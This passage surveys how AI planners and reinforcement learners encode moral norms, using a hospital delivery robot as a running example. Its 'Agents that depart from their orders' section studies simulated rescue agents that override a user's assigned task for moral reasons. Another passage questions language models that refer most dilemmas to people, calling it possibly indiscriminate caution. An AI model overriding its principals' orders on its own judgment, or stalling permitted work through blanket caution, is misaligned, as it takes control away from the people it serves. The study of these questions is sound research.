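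If the stakes have no limit, the designer could make the penalty infinite, so that a plan with a forbidden act never ranks above a plan without one. However, one false alarm and fifty false alarms would both score minus infinity, so the robot would have no reason to prefer fewer. Dreier instead suggests a lexically prior penalty, which ranks plans by their forbidden acts first and uses the fact values only to break ties. Plan D then ranks first at any stakes. But if only B and C were available, this ranking would choose C, while an absolute ban would permit neither.

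### Rules with prices

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) uses penalties to let agents break rules when the goal is important enough. In its traffic example, the penalty is 2 points for rolling past a stop sign, 3 for entering a closed road, and 1 to 3 for speeding, depending on how far the agent exceeds the limit. The program, written in Answer Set Programming, adds up a plan's points and records which rule each penalty comes from, so it can identify the violations afterwards.

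The agent has an emergency mode and a non-emergency mode. On one journey, the emergency plan takes 30 units of time and incurs 15 penalty points for speeding and driving through a "Do not enter" sign. The non-emergency plan takes 67 units and incurs none, partly because the agent stops for a school bus.

In non-emergency mode, the program minimises the penalty first and considers time only when penalties are equal. In emergency mode, it reverses this order. It never trades penalty points against time, so the size of a penalty matters only in comparison with other penalties. In an emergency, even a huge penalty would not stop the agent from choosing a quicker plan.

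That is a problem for rules that protect people. Tummala and Inclezan suggest a penalty of 50 points for failing to stop for pedestrians or a school bus, but also add a hard constraint that excludes any plan with such a penalty. The constraint alone excludes these plans, and the number 50 only marks which rules it covers. For cases like the trolley problem, they suggest replacing the constraint with a top-priority instruction to minimise those penalties. In one emergency test, their agent stopped for pedestrians, while an earlier system that considered only the number of steps drove on.

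In non-emergency mode, the hospital robot would choose plan D, the quickest delivery without a violation. In emergency mode, plans B and C would take equally long. If the penalty were 3 points for a lie and 2 for an intrusion, the robot would cross the patient's room. Tummala and Inclezan describe their framework as utilitarian, although its norms are obligations and prohibitions. The description fits how the agent compares violations, but it doesn't fit the hard constraint against them in non-emergency mode.

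### What a reward function can express

Penalties are also common in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. The usual reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, and is called Markov if that number depends only on the current state and action. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) calls a reward "consequentialist" only if it depends on the outcome and not on the actions. A penalty for lying itself would therefore not be consequentialist, even though an agent that maximises its total reward looks like a consequentialist.

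Simple prohibitions are easy to express as rewards. If forbidden actions earn −1 and all others earn 0, the best policies are those that never take a forbidden action, provided such policies exist. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that any policy that gives one fixed action for each state is also optimal under some reward.

Norms about a pattern of actions are harder to rewrite. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that for some sets of policies, no reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. An instruction to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is, defines one such set. So does an instruction to take a different action in each of two states when only two actions are available.

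A hospital version shows why. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries and must use the left corridor for one and the right corridor for the other, to share out the noise. Let l₁ and r₁ be the rewards for going left or right on the first trip, and l₂ and r₂ those for the second. Both acceptable orders must earn the highest total, M:

l₁ + r₂ = M and r₁ + l₂ = M.

Adding these gives (l₁ + l₂) + (r₁ + r₂) = 2M. Neither total in brackets can exceed M, so both must equal M. Using the same corridor twice is therefore just as good as switching, whatever numbers the designer chooses. The designer can prevent this by recording in the robot's state which corridor it used first, so that the second reward can depend on it. But each fact the robot must remember multiplies the number of states.

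Another solution is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that some combination of rewards can characterise any set of policies that give one action per state. In the corridor example, one reward could count trips through the left corridor and another trips through the right, with a minimum of one for each.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They tested random sets of policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and under nearly all settings some sets had no suitable reward. They proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Similarly, setting the hospital penalty to 3 works at the original stakes but not at higher ones.

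A strict norm combined with an objective is also difficult to express as a single reward. Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the ranking of all policies, not just identify the best one, because learning programs often fail to find the best. They prove that if a single reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can too. A single reward therefore cannot express lexical priority, or the aim of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, except in special cases such as a threshold that every policy meets.

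This result may seem to conflict with the penalty of 11, which ranks the hospital's five plans exactly as a lexically prior penalty would. But policies can also choose at random. Suppose a robot follows plan C with probability p and plan D otherwise. Its average score is

8(1 − p) − p = 8 − 9p.

With p = 0.1, the score is 7.1, above plan A's 4. A lexically prior penalty ranks this policy below plan A because the robot sometimes lies. A larger finite penalty makes the problem rarer but can't remove it. So if training stopped before reaching the best policy, the penalised score could rank a robot that lies in one delivery out of ten above one that always waits.

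Very large penalties also cause practical problems. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, a smooth penalty typically matches a constraint exactly only as its weight approaches infinity. Large weights can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs* (2026) describes two alternatives to a fixed penalty for controlling a building's heating and cooling. The first raises the penalty during training while average violations exceed a limit. The second uses a model to replace each proposed action with one predicted to meet the requirement. Adjusting the penalty controls only the average, so a hospital robot trained this way could still lie occasionally. Correcting each action would be stricter, but it depends on the model's predictions.

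### Keeping norms and values apart

A designer can avoid many of these conversions by keeping norms as hard constraints and values as objectives, as Sileno and Zurek do in their November 2026 architecture. If F, P and O are the sets of state-action pairs that the norms forbid, permit and require, the acceptable region AR is everything outside F under a permissive default and P ∪ O under a restrictive one. With v(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, the agent chooses

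a*(s) = the action a with the highest v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR.

AR contains every pair for a purely consequentialist agent, so it doesn't limit the agent's search for value. If the agent is purely deontic, v is 0 everywhere and the agent can take any acceptable action.

Virtue enters through the coordination of roles. The hospital robot might be a courier, which should be quick and must not leave medicine unattended, and also a visitor on the ward, which should be quiet and must not enter rooms uninvited. Sileno and Zurek describe each role by its norms N, a function Γ that combines its values into one score, and a procedure θ for resolving conflicts between norms. A composite role R has the same form:

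R = (N_R, Γ_R, θ_R).

N_R contains the norms of all the roles. Practical wisdom is the function that merges the roles' separate ways of weighing values into Γ_R, which then guides θ_R. The agent then solves the same problem as before, choosing the action with the highest combined value within the resolved region.

On this account, virtue is a source of norms and weights rather than a third kind of test. This captures the need to balance competing demands, but coordinating several roles doesn't make an agent virtuous, since a confidence trickster has to do it too. Sileno and Zurek allow for both virtuous and vicious roles, so something outside the formula has to determine which roles are virtuous.

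Sileno and Zurek also explain how to recast a consequentialist agent as a deontic one. If the agent maximises value, the designer writes an obligation to choose the best action, a*(s), in every state s. If it accepts any good enough result, the designer prohibits actions whose value falls below a threshold t. They call this recasting lossy because the new rules select the same actions but no longer contain the values that justified them.

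Suppose asking a nurse has the highest value, and the designer turns this into an obligation to ask. The hospital then finds that the interruptions harm other patients more than expected. A robot that still has v can lower the value of asking and choose to wait, while a robot that has only the obligation will keep asking. An advantage of the obligation is that an observer can check compliance by watching the robot, without waiting to see what happens to the patients.

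### When the admissible sets coincide

Dreier holds that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit. Critics object that the theories still explain those verdicts differently. W. D. Ross, for example, thought that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad only because it is wrong. On his view, a theory that explains the wrongness by the badness has the explanation backwards.

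The method also works in other directions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Kantian who declares that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. This yields utilitarian verdicts in Kantian language, so restating a theory in consequentialist terms can't show that it was already consequentialist. Paul Hurley denies that the method works for Aristotle or Kant, partly because it can omit features that their theories treat as relevant. Portmore, by contrast, defends the method, and in *Deontology Is Compatible with Act-Consequentialism* he rejects the textbook assumption that deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics exclude one another.

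Identical admissible sets in one planning problem are weak evidence that two norms are equivalent. A strict ban and a penalty of 3 both lead the hospital robot to plan D, but they diverge once the stakes rise or every available plan breaks a rule. A norm's type depends mostly on how the plans it permits change in such cases. A designer comparing two encodings can therefore learn more by varying the stakes and removing plans than by checking that both lead to plan D.

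If two norms agreed in every situation the robot could face, patients would see no difference in what it did, but their nurses might get different explanations. "Raising the alarm scored 7 and asking you scored 8" suggests that a more urgent delivery could justify a false alarm, whereas "I am not allowed to raise a false alarm" does not. If the people who maintain the robot came to disagree with it, they would revise a weight in the first case and a rule in the second.

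## What happens when no plan satisfies every norm?

Suppose the hospital gives its delivery robot four norms. The robot must not lie, must not enter a room without consent and must deliver the medicine, and the values of the facts in the final state must add up to at least 9. Only plans A and D satisfy the first three norms, but their totals are 4 and 8. The only plans that reach the required total are B and C. No plan satisfies all four norms, so the admissible set is empty and the robot faces a norm conflict. Staying put, which is plan E, doesn't resolve the conflict because it breaks the duty to deliver and has a total of 0.

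An agent can break a norm deliberately only if its model still contains the forbidden options. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an earlier agent, NoA, that labels forbidden actions instead of excluding them, so it can choose one when norms conflict.

### Where conflicts come from

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) defines a moral problem as a set of values Ω, an action theory γ that describes what each action changes, and a starting state s₀. The values are temporal formulas, such as always(¬lying), and include practical ones like not leaving doors open. The problem is a moral conflict if no plan of any length satisfies every value in Ω.

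The hospital robot's norms conflict only in some situations. If the corridor were clear, the robot could drive straight to the ward and satisfy all four norms. Other conflicts arise from every starting state. Suppose a robot must give a warning during each trip and must never make a noise, but its only warning device is a horn. Grandi and colleagues call this a physical conflict, because the action theory serves as the robot's laws of nature. A robot with a warning light could satisfy both norms. A logical conflict, such as the one between "always silent" and "eventually makes a noise", remains whatever actions the robot has available.

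Designers can look for situational conflicts before they deploy a robot. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) defines a rule as being in situational conflict if some course of events triggers it without breaking any rule so far, yet no continuation satisfies all the rules. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes one that a checking tool found in the rules for a patient-monitoring robot. While the robot is tracking the patient's vital signs outdoors, a new consent profile takes effect that rules out outdoor tracking. Stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring, so the controller gets stuck. The tool identifies the clashing rules, and people decide between them.

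### Giving up as few values as possible

An agent whose values conflict can set some aside until it can satisfy the rest. Grandi and colleagues call the reduced problem a contraction. Every plan generates one, made up of the values the plan satisfies, so the agent needs a contraction that gives up as little as possible. They define this in two ways. A contraction is minimal by inclusion if no other keeps all the same values and at least one more, and minimal by count if no other keeps a larger number of values.

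Neither measure resolves the hospital's conflict. Plans A and D violate the norm on the required total, plan B the norm on consent and plan C the norm on honesty. Each of these plans satisfies three of the four norms, so only plan E is eliminated. Grandi and colleagues give a starker example, in which a robot can avoid killing a human or avoid leaving a door open, but not both. Dropping either norm is a minimal contraction.

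They therefore sort the values into ranked sets Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ and use each set only to break ties that the sets above it leave. Let Satₖ(π) be the values in Ωₖ that plan π satisfies. Plan π₂ is better than plan π₁ if, for some rank k,

Satₖ(π₁) ⊂ Satₖ(π₂), and Satⱼ(π₁) = Satⱼ(π₂) for every j < k.

The symbol ⊂ means that π₂ satisfies every value in the set that π₁ does, and at least one more. The planner can instead compare the number of values each plan satisfies. Inclusion leaves two plans incomparable if, at the deciding rank, each satisfies a value that the other breaks. Counting avoids this, but it treats all the values in a set as equally important.

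A temporal formula is either true or false of a plan, and Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that come in degrees. A designer can partly overcome this limitation by using a series of thresholds, as in the last three rows of this table.

| Value | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never enters without consent | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
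| Delivers the medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total of at least 8 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total of at least 9 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total of at least 10 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

If the prohibitions and the duty to deliver form the top set, plans A and D satisfy every norm in it, and D wins because its total reaches 8. If the three totals form the top set, plan C wins before the planner checks for the lie. Inclusion and counting give the same result in both cases.

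The ranking also makes choices easy to explain. Whenever one plan ranks above another, the reason is a single value or set of values, so the robot can tell the nurse that it asked for help because a false alarm would have been a lie.

### The robot's own goals

Grandi and colleagues rank the robot's goals, which they call desires, against its values. The robot's degree of morality, μ, is the goals' position in that ranking. With m sets of values, μ ranges from 1, where the goals come before every value, to m + 1, where they come last.

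The paper's example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person blocking its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Its first value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. Its goals are to reach its destination and to do so without delay.

| Degree of morality | Order of priority | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
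|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Safety, politeness, delivery | Asks | Asks |
| 2 | Safety, delivery, politeness | Sounds the horn | Asks |
| 1 | Delivery, safety, politeness | Sounds the horn | Sounds the horn |

Grandi and colleagues recommend restricting this robot to degrees 2 and 3, so that its goals can never override safety. They suggest degree 2 for an urgent delivery to an operation in progress. The name seems wrong for that case, because a robot that annoys a bystander to help a patient in surgery is hardly less moral than one that waits. The patient's need is a moral reason, and a designer could add it to the values without changing μ.

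### Ranking by degree of violation

Planners for self-driving cars also rank norms, but they measure how badly a path breaks each one. In an example from *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026), a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so the car cannot both stay in its lane and make progress. Avoiding a collision has the highest priority. The planner chooses a path that returns to the lane over one that makes slightly more progress but never returns.

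Halder and colleagues round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and pack the levels into a single number, with the highest priority first, so that an ordinary optimiser can handle the ranking. In decimal terms, violations of 0, 3 and 7 would become 037, and a rise in the first digit would outweigh any change in the others. The rounding makes a single score possible but ignores small differences.

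A rulebook doesn't require a complete ranking of its rules. One rule may outrank another, as avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), but two rules may also rank equally or have no ranking relative to each other. In *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), each rule r assigns a plan a number of at least 0 for how badly the plan violates it. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

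If the hospital declines to rank honesty against consent but puts both above punctuality, plan D still beats plans B and C. If D is unavailable, B and C are incomparable. That seems reasonable when nobody has decided which of the two norms matters more, but the robot then needs another way to choose.

### Conflicts among several agents

*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023) extends the ranked method to several agents that share one list of values. In its example, a childcare robot distributes toys to two children. The top set of values requires that each child end up with a toy, the second bans taking toys from others, and the third requires that both children end up with the same number. The ban is deontological and the other values are consequentialist, so one ranking can hold both types of norm.

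Rob can satisfy every norm by giving one toy to each child when there are two toys, but no plan satisfies every norm when there is only one. The best plan under the ranking is then to give the toy to one child, which satisfies that child's need and the ban. If equality is ranked first instead, Rob keeps the toy and neither child gets one.

Rob can plan that way only if a central planner coordinates all three. If Rob doesn't know what the children will do, Rob can compare the plans by their best outcomes (optimism) or by their worst (pessimism). All the plans have the same worst case, in which Adam blocks every move Rob makes and Beth causes as much trouble as possible, so pessimism can't help Rob choose between them. Optimism rules out plans in which Rob takes a toy, since those break the ban whatever the children do. But when several agents could empty a bin, an optimist sees no difference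 between emptying it and doing nothing, because in the best case somebody else does it.

Grandi and colleagues therefore add two kinds of blame. An agent is passively to blame for a violation if it could have prevented the violation, given what the other agents did. It is actively to blame if its plan guarantees the violation whatever the others do. An agent that leaves the bin full risks passive blame, so an agent that wants to avoid blame will empty it. Grandi and colleagues define both kinds of blame but do not give a full ranking of plans based on them.

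### Norms that people teach and revise

A fixed ranking doesn't suit norms that people keep changing. In an example from Olson and colleagues, Karli revises what an AI agent may do with her medical records, and they resolve the conflict between her statements by comparing their scope and timing.

| Scope of the two norms | Norm that prevails where they conflict |
|---|---|
| Same scope | The later one |
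| Permission narrower than the prohibition | The later one |
| Prohibition narrower than the permission | The prohibition, in either order |
| Partial overlap | The prohibition, in either order |

If Karli first tells the agent to share her health conditions with her children and later tells it not to share her medical records, the agent stops telling the children. If she allows it to share her records but also tells it not to upset her husband, it may share them only when doing so won't upset him.

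The agent, SocialBot, uses a hierarchical planner, which applies methods to break a task into smaller ones. Olson and colleagues add the norm to the methods' preconditions. If Jan asks what Karli likes and SocialBot can't prove that Karli would permit an answer, it replies that it can't say.

The researchers tested SocialBot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues covering every combination of conflict type, statement and query in their design, and it answered all of them correctly. This shows that the program applies the rules reliably, but it is weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean, because the researchers supplied the correct answers. In one dialogue, Plato tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says it may share his juice preferences. The researchers count "I can't say" as the correct answer to Socrates, but a human listener could reasonably take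 the second statement as an exception for juice.

The method also avoids the hardest conflicts. It treats obligations as permissions, so two duties to act can never conflict, and SocialBot can always decline to answer. A hospital robot can't do that if declining would leave a patient without medicine. Olson and colleagues also consider only one person's norms at a time, so the method can't settle a disagreement between Karli and her doctor.

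### Agents that depart from their orders

A user's order can conflict with other obligations. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) simulates a rescue vehicle whose user orders it to save a particular victim. On the way, the vehicle may come across other victims, or hazard zones that a norm forbids it to enter. A "rebel" agent changes its list of tasks during the mission for a moral reason.

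The utilitarian agent scores a state by

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time,

and diverts to another victim if picking that person up would raise U. The deontic agent ignores other victims and avoids hazard zones. The utilitarian-deontic agent diverts only if the diversion both raises U and respects the norm. The dutiful agent adds the condition that it must still be able to complete the assigned rescue.

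Each agent ran the same 1,000 random scenarios on a 20 × 20 grid, with five victims, five hazard zones of 4 × 4 cells and a deadline of 45 time units for each victim. These are the results when crossing a hazard zone broke the norm but took no extra time.

| Agent | Diverts to other victims | Avoids hazard zones | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
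| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

The dutiful agent also saved more people on average (1.54) than the utilitarian-deontic agent (1.36). None of the three norm-following agents ever entered a hazard zone. In a second version, each move into a hazard cell took six time units instead of one. The amoral agent's success rate then fell to 72.6%, below the deontic agent's 81.3% and the dutiful agent's 81.2%, because its short cuts through hazard cells used up the time victims had left.

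Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a separate component of moral rebellion. Comparing the last two agents in the table supports this, but the utilitarian agents perform poorly partly because they evaluate only the state just after the pickup, when the new passenger has already added 50 points and the assigned victim may not yet have died. A utilitarian agent that predicted the state at the end of the mission would count that death.

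A hospital robot built like the dutiful agent would pass a patient in cardiac arrest if stopping to help would make a routine delivery late. This simulation can't reveal that weakness because all the victims in it matter equally.

### Is a strict ranking defensible?

The rescue results also show that a strict norm can prevent an agent from saving a victim. When hazard zones took no extra time to cross, the amoral agent saved the assigned victim in every scenario, while the deontic and dutiful agents failed in about 19% of them. The zones cover at most a fifth of the grid, so in most of the failures the victim was probably inside one. The norm takes priority over saving a life even though entering a zone harms nothing in that version of the model.

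Under any strict ranking, the smallest breach of a higher norm outweighs the gravest breach of a lower one. If a hospital robot's only options were to wait while a patient died or to raise a false alarm, putting honesty first would make it wait. Reversing the order would make it lie even to save a minute. The designer can split the honesty norm, ranking "no deception that endangers anyone" first, the patient's life second and "no other deception" third. This is probably the best fix that keeps a strict ranking, but every split requires another judgement about which cases each part covers, and with enough splits the designer is weighing the norms case by case.

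Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that strict priority fails when an agent is unsure whether an act breaks the top norm. If any chance of a breach is enough to forbid an act, almost everything is forbidden, but if only certainty is enough, the norm almost never applies. A cut-off in between leads to a paradox. If the robot may take a risk of up to 1% of entering a room without consent, it may make either of two deliveries that each carry a 0.6% risk, but not both, because their combined risk is about 1.2%.

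Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, replies that the critics assume a single scale of value. He builds on two ideas from Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020): using separate scales for things like lives and headaches, and ignoring risks that are small enough. To prevent problems when small risks add up, Smith proposes defining "small enough" by how abnormal an outcome would be, not by its probability. He argues only that decision theory can represent strict priority, not that anything deserves it, so a designer who uses a ranking still needs a moral argument for its order.

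### Weighing the norms

Many philosophers would weigh the norms instead. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates points out it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, he means that repaying debts isn't always right, not that it's morally unimportant. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes the general method, in which each consideration supports a provisional "ought" and the agent judges how relevant and how strong each consideration is in context before reaching a verdict. It also notes that some philosophers think certain dilemmas can't be resolved.

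Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give a procedure for weighing norms against each other. Their vacuum-cleaning robot can suspend a norm at any time step, but incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 for keeping people from injury. The penalty is multiplied by 0.99 for each time step that passes, so later violations count slightly less.

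In one test, the robot finds broken glass that would damage it and could injure a person who walks in. The person has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step, so ignoring the glass for one step costs at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up costs 200, so the robot does that. In another test, the robot can warn the person, who is probably on the phone, and then leave the glass where it is. That costs

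5 × 0.99 × 0.8 + 1/(1 − 0.99) = 103.96,

so the robot interrupts the call.

Both decisions are sensible, but the second depends on the discount factor. The 100 in the sum is the penalty for leaving the room dirty for ever. With a discount factor of 0.995, it would be 200, and the robot would damage itself to avoid a brief interruption and a permanent mess. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting future wrongs is debatable. Halder and colleagues add that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. Weighing norms avoids the worst results of a strict ranking only if the chosen weights still make sense in untested situations.

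### Handing the conflict to a person

The robot can also ask someone for help. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) distinguishes delegating a conflict, which makes an outside authority responsible for resolving it, from transferring control. A nurse who tells the robot which plan to follow is resolving a delegated conflict, while one who carries the medicine to the ward in the robot's place has taken control.

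In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), six language models faced dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a collection of cases about whom a self-driving car should spare, and referred between 68% and 100% of them to a person. The paper interprets this as appropriate uncertainty, but it could also be indiscriminate caution. A car about to crash has no time to wait for an answer. The hospital robot usually does, but it is carrying out plan A or plan E while it waits, so the designer has to choose what it does if nobody answers.

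The robot must also act on the answer. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested ten vision-language models of the kind that plan for household robots, using 8,707 computer-generated scenes. In one, the robot can mop up water in a hallway or comfort a woman who is crying there. Without instructions about which value to prioritise, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value that conflicted with these preferences, they chose the wrong action about 80% of the time, partly because they couldn't tell which action served that value. A planner with an explicit ranking doesn't have this problem, because a nurse's answer can change the order.

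A person can also add a plan that the robot didn't have. If the nurse calls the patient whose room is on the way and he agrees to let the robot through, the robot can cross the room with his consent and without breaching anyone's privacy. The medicine arrives on time, the total is 10, and the robot satisfies all four norms.

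## What changes when outcomes are uncertain?

So far, each of the hospital robot's plans has had a known outcome. In a real corridor, the obstruction may not clear, the nurse may be busy, and somebody may step in front of the robot. The robot then needs a policy instead of a plan, and it has to check that policy against its norms.

### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

The usual model for problems with uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process. Like a planning model, it has states and actions, but it replaces fixed effects with a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function scores each step, and d(s) is the probability that the agent starts in s. The value of a policy π in a state, Vπ(s), is the average total reward that an agent following π collects from s onwards, with later rewards discounted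 by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step.

An occupancy measure records how often, on average, the agent takes each action in each state, with the same discount:

μ(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t).

Suppose the robot waits at the obstruction, and each minute of waiting has a 50% chance of ending with the corridor clear. On average it waits two minutes. With γ = 0.9, the occupancy of "wait" is 1 + 0.45 + 0.45² + … = 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82.

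The value of a policy is a weighted sum of its occupancies, Σ μ(s, a) · r(s, a), where r(s, a) is the average reward for taking a in s. A solver can therefore find the best policy by linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum under linear conditions. These conditions ensure that the occupancies describe a possible policy, since an agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The probability of choosing a in s is then μ(s, a) divided by the total occupancy of s. A norm that is a linear condition on μ can be added to the same program.

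### Task value under a moral constraint

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, built a method on this idea. They reject the simpler approach of adding penalties to the reward, because small changes to a reward can cause large changes in behaviour and because a single score converts moral considerations into task performance without anyone deciding the rate. Their system keeps the task in one module and the ethics in another. A moral principle ρ accepts or rejects each policy, and the system solves

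maximise Vπ over all policies π, subject to ρ(π).

The policies that ρ accepts form an admissible set. Svegliato and colleagues offer three versions of ρ, which they describe as simplified:

1. Forbidden states, after divine command theory, which bases morality on what a divine being commands or forbids: T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f.
2. Neglected duties, after W. D. Ross's theory of duties that can conflict: Σ d(s) · Jπ(s) ≤ τ. Here τ is a tolerance and Jπ(s) is the expected penalty from s onwards, so that Jπ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · [penalties for the duties neglected in s′ + Jπ(s′)].
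3. Exemplary conduct, after virtue ethics: for every state s, the pair (s, π(s)) occurs in at least one trajectory in M, a set of recorded courses of action by a moral exemplar.

Suppose the sums of fact values serve as the value of the hospital robot's task, and the forbidden states are "staff deceived" and "in a patient's room without consent". The first constraint rules out plans B and C, and the best remaining plan is D, at 8. Without the constraint, the robot would choose plan C, at 10. Svegliato and colleagues call such a loss the price of morality, which here is 10 − 8 = 2. In general it is

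ψ = the largest difference, over all states s, between the values of the best policy and the best acceptable policy.

Because the definition takes the largest difference, a single state that the robot rarely visits can determine the price.

Under the second constraint, if each lie or intrusion carries a penalty of 1 and the tolerance τ is 0.1, the best policy is random. The robot raises a false alarm in one delivery out of ten and asks the nurse in the other nine, for an average reward of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. A hospital would presumably intend the tolerance as an allowance for accidents, but the solver uses all of it for deliberate lies because they yield the highest reward.

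If chance can carry the robot into a state where no exemplar was recorded, the virtue-based constraint permits no action there and may reject every policy. Svegliato and colleagues call a system with no acceptable policy unrealizable. They advise its developer to reconsider the moral implications, and to change the model or the moral information only if that is safe.

These principles don't translate exactly into conditions on μ. The condition for forbidden states ignores states that the policy never reaches, which is an improvement. But because occupancies are discounted, neglecting a duty later counts for less, whereas J counts it in full. The condition for exemplary conduct is μ(s, a) ≤ 1 for exemplary actions and μ(s, a) ≤ 0 for all others. Read literally, it would stop the robot from waiting at the obstruction even if every exemplar waited there, because the occupancy of waiting is 1.82.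 Raising the limit for exemplary actions to 1/(1 − γ) would solve this.

### Driving simulations and a user study

Svegliato and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on a simulated self-driving car. The car chose a route through a small city and, for each road, whether to drive at the speed limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. Pedestrian traffic had a 20% chance of being heavy, and the car observed it before choosing its speed. The table gives the price of morality on three journeys, as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy.

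| Constraint | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: driving above the limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also forbidden: driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars: cautious drivers | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
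| Exemplars: cautious drivers, and drivers who avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

Following the cautious exemplars and avoiding the longer list of forbidden states reduce performance by the same amount on all three journeys. The exemplars drove at the speed limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, which is also the fastest that the prohibitions allow, so the "virtue-based" and "divine command" cars probably drove the same way.

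The last row is puzzling because the formula passes an action if any exemplar performed it. Adding exemplars can therefore only allow more actions and should never raise the price. The simulation evidently treated avoiding highways and crowded places as an extra requirement.

In the user study, seven experts in planning and robotics each programmed the car twice, in random order, once by defining duties and a tolerance and once by changing the reward function. The car could drive above the limit in light traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once on average. It could never drive above the limit in heavy traffic. Every policy made with duties and a tolerance was optimal and met these requirements, whereas most of those made by changing the reward function were either too slow or broke them. Defining duties and a tolerance took 24 minutes on average, and changing the reward function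 took 45. Seven people is a small sample, and the task favoured the new method because a tolerance expresses requirements like "at most once on average". The study still gives some evidence that penalties are hard to set by hand, even for experts.

### Absolute rules under risk

The simulated car could avoid forbidden states with certainty because those states depended on its own choice of speed, but an agent cannot always guarantee that it will avoid a collision. Suppose each of the hospital robot's drives carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of hitting somebody, and "collision" is a forbidden state. The first constraint requires the probability of entering a forbidden state to be exactly zero, so it rules out plans A to D, all of which involve driving. Only plan E is still allowed, and if the robot also has a duty to deliver the medicine, plan E is ruled out too.

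The difficulty that Huemer raised for strict priority affects absolute moral rules in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces it to debates about cases where every outcome is certain, such as the trolley problem, because the principles these cases suggest are hard to extend to risky acts. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) considers a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody knows whether the skier means to kill. A rule against killing the innocent doesn't settle how sure the rescuers must be that the skier isn't innocent before they shoot.

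Designers have several ways of letting the robot drive, and each gives something up.

| Remedy | Result for the hospital robot | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore any risk below a cut-off, one drive at a time | Every drive passes if the cut-off is 1 in 500 | The total risk has no limit, and over 1,000 drives the chance of at least one collision is 63% |
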